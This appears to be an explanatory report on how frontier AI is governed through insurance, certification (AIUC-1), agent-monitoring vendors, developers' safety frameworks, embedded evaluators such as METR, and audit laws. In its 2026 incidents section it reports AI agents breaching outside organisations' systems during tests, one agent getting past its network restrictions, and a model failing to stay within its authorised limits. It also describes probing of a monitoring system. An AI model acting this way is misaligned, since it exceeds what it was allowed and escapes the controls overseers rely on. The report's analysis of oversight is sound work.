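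Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, regards the faster adoption as a benefit. He argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that people board aircraft without hesitation because flying has become so safe, and that cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, lets companies do business online. He expects AI to stall unless somebody reduces its risks, and he wants investors to make money from doing so. Ralston has a financial interest, since he runs a fund that invests in safety vendors. Its holdings include Lucid Computing, which verifies where a company's AI is running, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

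Ralston's aviation example depends on much more than profit. American airlines shared data voluntarily, but under a regulator and alongside an independent accident investigator. Ralston also doubts that profit-seeking companies can deal with misaligned systems that threaten human survival, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, or a society that can no longer agree on what is real. For those problems, he wants public money, international cooperation and continued research.

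### Monitoring software

Many of the new vendors focus on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as issuing refunds or updating records. Security software traditionally checks whether a user has permission for each action, but an agent can do harm through a series of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read a customer's file and to send emails outside the company could leak the file by reading it and then emailing its contents to an outsider.

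Kyvvu, a Dutch start-up, sells software that runs inside an AI agent and compares each proposed action with everything the agent has already done in that task. It then allows the action, issues a warning or blocks it. The rules are fixed, so a compliance officer can read them, and the same sequence always gets the same verdict. Kyvvu has customers in Dutch finance, insurance and healthcare, according to IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026). However, fixed rules catch only the dangerous sequences that somebody thought of beforehand. Hazard studies in chemical plants have the same weakness.

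Kontext places its checks between an AI agent and the tools it uses, according to Tech.eu's *Kontext raises $4M for runtime security platform for AI agents* (2026). A customer can first run the software in an observation-only mode to see what it would have blocked, then switch on enforcement later. This makes the product easier to sell, but if the customer never switches on enforcement, the software only records accidents without preventing them.

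A larger vendor, Pluto Security, has raised $42 million and claims more than 40 corporate customers, according to Beinsure's *Pluto Security raises $42 mn to secure enterprise AI apps and agents* (2026). Kontext raised $4 million and Kyvvu €1 million. All three have persuaded investors that a market exists. They publish information about their products' features and customers, but not how many incidents those customers had before and after buying.

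### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC has gone further than most vendors by combining a standard, tests and insurance. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly chief operating officer of METR, which researches the dangers of AI models. They consulted about 250 security and risk managers, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. The company raised $40 million in its latest funding round (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

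The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC puts an agent through about 5,000 test scenarios based on real failures. Some test whether the agent can be talked into ignoring its restrictions, and others whether it invents facts or reveals private data. AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. An outside audit firm collects evidence about the procedures of the company seeking certification. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised to do the audits.

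A certified company also gets a badge to put on its website and sales material, as one customer explains in Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists certified companies in its public registry. The alliance's recognition should help AIUC-1 spread, but the alliance helped develop the standard, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

The most detailed outside criticism is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Zeltser, a security executive. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A buyer may use a different agent. The company also picks its own auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to make their audits quick and easy. A company may be able to meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

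Zeltser worries most that AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated grades to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

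Hartford Steam Boiler combined inspection with insurance for the same reason, and it seems to have worked. But the incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to AIUC's press release about its first policy, "leading insurers" provide the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC earns income from certification while they pay for its mistakes, although they could stop working with it. Buyers should ask how much of each loss AIUC bears.

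### Insurance for AI agents

In February 2026, AIUC announced the first policy linked to its certificate. The customer was ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices and supplies businesses with voice agents for sales and customer support. The policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The purchase shows only that someone was willing to sell such a policy, although Kvist called ElevenLabs the first company to prove that the model works.

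Competitors have followed, including Harbor, a start-up founded by four Stanford classmates that is developing insurance for AI agents (Sellers (2026), in *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*). In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses, because standard policies increasingly exclude AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Some buyers will therefore pay separately for protection they used to get, perhaps unknowingly, from an ordinary business policy.

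Insurers call such unintended protection "silent" cover. In July 2026 AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that it makes up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI, which would leave most of the risk unpriced. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the insurance industry thought the warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Both views could be right, because AI is already leading to large claims and AIUC benefits if insurers become alarmed. In one case, a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI summaries.

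Kvist, quoted in Fortune (2025), argues that insurers can often make companies "take certain steps in order to get certified". Neely, a consultant, goes further and claims that nobody can deploy an AI agent that nobody will insure. But unless a customer, lender or law stops it, a business can use an uninsured agent, just as early boiler owners could run uninsured boilers.

Few figures are available on premiums, limits and claims for policies covering AI agents, so it is too early to tell whether insurers charge less to cover safer agents. Nobody appears to have published the most useful evidence, a comparison of incidents at certified companies and similar uncertified ones. Even that comparison could make certification look more effective than it is, because careful companies may be keener to get certified.

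### When insurance reduces harm

An AI company with insurance may take less care, as an insured boiler owner might, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out when insurers overcome this problem for AI. Trout asks whether companies take more care with insurance than they would if they faced only the market and the courts. He works for AIUC, which would benefit from wider demand for AI insurance, although he states that AIUC did not fund the research.

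Insurers can help most where companies would otherwise take far too little care. Trout expects this of frontier developers because they are racing for market share, can free-ride on one another's safety research, and share a reputation that one bad accident could ruin. He also expects a "winner's curse". The company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A company can learn that it was too optimistic from small, frequent failures, but not from disasters that haven't happened yet.

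Trout thinks insurers have much less to correct when a product's accidents are small and frequent, because customers complain and courts already punish the maker. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent releases sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies more careful. By this reasoning, AIUC's policy for voice agents that misinform customers covers the kind of risk where insurance improves safety least.

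Whether insurers actually reduce harm then depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Rare, very large AI losses |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, whom an insurer can afford to inspect closely | Met, because few companies train frontier models |
| Enough money at stake that the insurer studies the danger before selling a policy | Not met, because policies have low limits and exclude most catastrophes |
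| Clear and strict liability, so that preventing harm saves more than hiding evidence | Not met, because there is almost no case law |
| A specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, with little competition | Not met by default |
| Harm that appears quickly and has an identifiable cause | Met by some sudden accidents, but not by slow or widely spread harm |
| Dangers that insurers have at least thought of | Partly met |

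Trout doesn't expect the market to meet the missing conditions without help. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways AI might cause a catastrophe. He proposes a law that would make a few frontier developers carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. The law would also bar them from using a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the business that owns it, because a captive has no reason to restrain its owner.

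Insurers told Trout they might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year, while the same amount of cyber insurance would usually cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. He expects hardly anyone to offer a policy above about $500 million. Governments could respond by encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and threatening to make insurers share the risk in a joint pool if the developers didn't.

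A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from the developers, as American nuclear operators lend inspectors to one another. But the companies whose behaviour needs correcting would own the insurer. Trout hopes that a strong financial rating would keep it from giving in to pressure to charge too little. The nuclear mutual, NEIL, is a less encouraging example than he suggests, because it seems to have done little while Peach Bottom deteriorated.

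### Losses too rare to price and too large to cover

Boiler insurers could learn from frequent accidents, but an insurer of frontier AI developers would have very few. If 1% of the 2,500 boilers that Hartford Steam Boiler covered in 1869 had exploded each year, the company would have seen 25 explosions annually and could soon have learned which defects mattered. If five AI developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, their insurer would expect one about every 20 years, and the technology would be very different by then.

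Trout replies that insurers don't always wait for accidents. For hurricanes and terrorism, they model how the damage would happen. He finds that they have done fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure exactly, and badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks or the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. He therefore wants insurers to search systematically for new threats. That would help, but the next dangerous use of AI may well be one that nobody has thought of.

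Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is less reassuring than he suggests. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk well, but by his own standard a figure below 40 per cent suggests that they were charging too much. Either way, the figure shows that insurers stayed profitable but doesn't show whether their customers suffered fewer attacks.

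Two academics, Schwarcz and Wolff, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Insurers might then base premiums on a developer's size, so one that spent $20 million on better safeguards would pay the same as before. Trout accepts the difficulty but argues that even a crude premium would discourage companies from deploying AI too widely, because a bigger operation would cost more to insure. Insurers can also require particular precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they insist on a second proof of identity at login. That would work for frontier models only if somebody knew which precautions prevent catastrophes, and most of the people who might know now work for the developers.

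Even an insurer that solved these problems couldn't cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. AIUC and its co-authors estimate that an AI catastrophe might cause about $100 billion of direct damage, of which a $2 billion policy would pay only 2%. Trout doubts that the gap would matter much for safety, since a company with billions at stake may already be taking nearly every precaution it can. But if the developer couldn't pay the rest, victims could be left without full compensation. Trout has suggested that the government insure losses too large for commercial insurers and charge developers according to their risk. A public agency would then have to judge how dangerous each company is.

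## AI developers' own commitments and the laws on outside auditors

Most people who can judge the danger of a frontier AI model work for the company that trained it. Frontier developers have therefore written many of their industry's safety rules, and they run most of the tests. During developers' tests in 2026, several of their models got into other organisations' computer systems. By December, two developers had agreed to host outside evaluators, and governments had begun to ask for audits.

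### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling models that could do great harm. It usually names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests every new model against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it, such as blocking certain requests or protecting the model better against theft.

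Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In May 2024, 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised to publish one. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had done so by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Voluntary adoption was much faster than it had been for seat belts or air brakes, but publishing a plan costs very little.

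Developers also publish reports, often called system cards, that describe the tests of their models and the results. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The FDA can check a drug company's calculations against patients' records, but readers of a system card usually have only the company's summary.

California turned part of this practice into law in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But each company still decides what its framework contains, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

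Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead offered a published safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

This is free riding, because Anthropic's reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer reasons the same way, nobody pauses. The pledge, which would have cost Anthropic more than any other part of the framework, lasted less than two and a half years.

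### The Frontier Model Forum

If no developer will hold back alone, developers could act together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and pays for some outside research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, new threats and worrying abilities in their models.

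The Forum has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A member that ignored its guidance would risk at most its membership, and could go on training and selling models without belonging to the Forum. INPO's members, by contrast, needed their mutual insurer and answered to a regulator that could close their plants.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) ask what the Forum could learn from aviation and nuclear power. They use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons from each industry, which they turn into five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI safety, because developers have the expertise and money to deal with new risks, and that such schemes need not burden companies excessively.

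Giving regulators some of the work seems right, because the airlines' and nuclear operators' schemes both worked alongside a regulator. Those schemes are much weaker precedents for one that works without a regulator, as the Forum does in the United States.

Simpson and colleagues also discuss a consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute set up, so they did not expect industry to organise everything itself. They published in January 2025, before developers faced serious accidents of their own.

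### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. The earliest tests took place in April. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case, and Meta has also disclosed that models reached beyond a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

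These accidents count against the idea that insiders see dangers first. The developers had the logs and the expertise, but some of the breaches went unreported for months. A rule that covered only finished products would not have applied to them, because the models were still in testing.

The companies' response was better. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The non-profit evaluator METR published its own investigation the same day, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that accidents with any new technology are unavoidable and that the industry needed "a great culture of transparent reporting about them", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The makers of leaded petrol and PFAS behaved much worse when they discovered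 that their products were dangerous.

Both companies also stopped some of their work:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and for several weeks some of its riskier training environments |
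| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests |

Companies in earlier industries rarely delayed their main product for safety unless the government ordered it. OpenAI delayed its main product without such an order, within weeks of its accident and while competing with Anthropic and Google for customers. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will make a large sacrifice for safety.

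But the pauses came after the harm, when both companies had reason to fear lawsuits and new laws. An agent that breaks into strangers' computers is also hard to sell, so OpenAI may have been protecting its business as much as the public. The pauses were short, except for the September ones, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

Outsiders could check only some of this. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, so OpenAI could not have pretended to shelve a release. But training runs take place in private data centres, so the public has to rely on the company to say whether a run has stopped, which parts have stopped, and why they start again. The public also has to rely on the company to disclose accidents that no victim notices.

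### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators check such claims by working inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are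 built.

If Anthropic removes something, METR can publicly describe the removal and say whether it thought this was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also set up two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

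METR had much less freedom in its earlier reviews. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, it relied partly on internal documents that Anthropic chose to share, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. But METR needed each company's approval to publish that company's confidential evidence. An inspector who needs such approval can find a problem but may be unable to warn anyone outside the company.

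Even limited access has been useful. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's engineers had missed these, although they knew the system far better than the outside tester did.

Some security specialists doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice.

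An INPO inspection took about 20 people roughly five weeks, or 100 person-weeks. Six people at Anthropic would put in nearly 300 in a year, so the team is not absurdly small. But a nuclear plant changes slowly and INPO's inspectors knew what a good one looked like, whereas METR has to design many of its tests as it goes along.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a developer. But it depends on developers for access to their models and for the computing credits to run them. The arrangement is also voluntary, and Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator. If METR published something very damaging, the public would learn a lot from whether Anthropic kept working with it.

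OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues they lack the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. It may widen access in a later phase.

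### What a rigorous audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a proper audit. It proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare their practices with relevant standards. It argues that publishing more documents cannot replace this, because some details would help criminals or competitors and most readers could not interpret them.

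One proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet possible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company was deceiving them about something important.

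Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes close to the second. So no audit available today can guarantee that a determined company is hiding nothing, though employees who talk to the auditors make hiding things harder.

The audit should cover the whole company because a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it. Auditors would examine internal use of models, security against theft, allocation of computing power and how managers make safety decisions. They would interview staff as well as test models. The incidents of July 2026, six months after the paper appeared, support this because they were partly the fault of how companies had set up their tests.

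An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine thorough periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

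The paper's proposed rules on independence address problems seen with Boeing's delegated engineers and the credit-rating agencies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the developer. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

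The paper proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would approve the body's standards, so the body could not lower them on its own to please the industry.

The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the AI insurer AIUC and UL Solutions, a descendant of the fire insurers' electrical laboratory. These organisations could gain work if audits became common. Still, several of the recommendations would make auditors' work harder, and not all the contributors endorsed every claim.

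### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

- The staff who build and run models monitor their abilities and behaviour, and keep them from getting into outside systems.
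- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The Accord also does not say who counts as qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could help design a company's safeguards, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, but she describes the gap accurately.

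If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to have it fixed. The Accord provides no penalty if the committee doesn't, and no duty to tell the public. Trump called the agreement morally binding. The Accord states that it may one day make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The Accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a court adopted that view, a developer that had skipped the audit would find it harder to defend itself after an accident, so liability could partly make up for the Accord's gaps.

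The administration has begun to set deadlines for the Accord. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review their compliance. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, but the companies will largely decide how demanding the requirements are, as with the carmakers' pledge on emergency braking.

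Trump had already accepted a role for the government in June, when he signed an order on reviewing powerful models before release. A May draft allowed 90 days for each review. Trump delayed it after industry objected, and the signed version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Government testers can also know things that developers don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Even if a company is the first to see that its model can answer a question about pathogens, government scientists may be the only people who can tell how dangerous the answer is.

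### Audits under state and European law

State legislators have been more willing than the federal government to require outside checks. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028.

A mandatory annual audit is much better than a voluntary one, because a developer cannot cancel it when the findings become awkward. But some developers release several models a year, so an auditor could approve one model's safeguards in January and know nothing about the model that replaces it in March. The audits will be most useful if a new model or an accident triggers an extra review. Their value will also depend on whether a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

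California's SB 813 grew out of a different model, developed by the non-profit Fathom, in which the state licenses private bodies to set standards and check companies. The bill's original 2025 text let the attorney general designate these bodies. If a developer chose to have a model certified by one of them, it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage the model later caused. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation if the body lost its independence from the industry or if a model it had certified caused serious harm.

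The legal defence was meant to encourage developers to volunteer for certification. But a boiler insurer lost money when it misjudged a boiler, while under the original SB 813 an injured person could be left with the losses if a private body certified a developer carelessly. Competing bodies might also set weaker requirements to attract developers, and the attorney general might notice only after an accident. The advantage of private bodies is that they can revise their tests quickly, without waiting for a legislature. This matters because, as Fathom admitted in 2025, "we don't even know what we don't know yet".

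California's bill AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make auditors enrol with the state before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It does not decide which companies need an audit. A public register would at least let customers find out who had checked a product and whether anyone had complained about the auditor.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

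The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access, a power that INPO lacked when Philadelphia Electric withheld its records.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor sees | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR can publish its findings |
| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified | The developer's board should have the fault fixed |
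| SB 813, original 2025 text | The developer picks from bodies the state has approved | Depends on each body's approved plan | Loss of the certificate and the legal defence |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, at public expense | Documents and the model, including source code | Orders to change or withdraw the model, and fines |

Strong powers do not guarantee good inspections, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX showed. The Commission has to compete with AI companies for people who can evaluate a frontier model, and those companies pay far more. The Act is also designed for models that reach the European market, so the Commission has less control over a model that a company keeps for its own use in America.

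Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, considers the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed in an open letter of 13 October. They want an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

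LeCun's view is not a reason to reject the proposal. Boiler explosions and the MAX crashes were engineering failures too, and inspectors and incident records are useful against such failures.

RAND, a research organisation, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. It questions whether self-regulation is adequate while companies compete so hard, but also warns that very strict security rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. The Illinois law partly avoids this problem by requiring audits only of large developers.

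### A standards authority run by developers

Developers have plans for a stronger body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Industry would provide most of the funding so that the organisation could afford good engineers and enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

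Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on press reports. The companies have not said what it could do to a developer that broke its rules.

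This is the nearest the developers' public plans come to an INPO for AI, but the model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the American stockbrokers who fund it. Hassabis did tell a summit in Dublin in October that AI companies should bring in experts on containment from nuclear power and biology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

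FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business. It has that power because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it. A firm that dislikes FINRA's inspectors therefore cannot resign and keep trading with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight for their authority as well. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead alone. As it stands, a developer could refuse to join the authority, or leave after a bad report, and go on releasing models.

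Smaller companies fear the opposite, that the authority will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The boiler code partly supports his worry, because two insiders used it to drive a small competitor out of business. A standard that required very expensive tests could also drive out small companies, even if nobody cheated. Government approval of the rules would help with enforcement, and it would also help with this problem, because an official could reject a test that did more to exclude competitors than to improve safety.

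Meanwhile, developers have continued to sign broader promises. In November, ten of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in a declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

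On 4 December King Charles presented another set of principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from most of the leading American companies. Under these principles, developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The backers did not design the principles to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).
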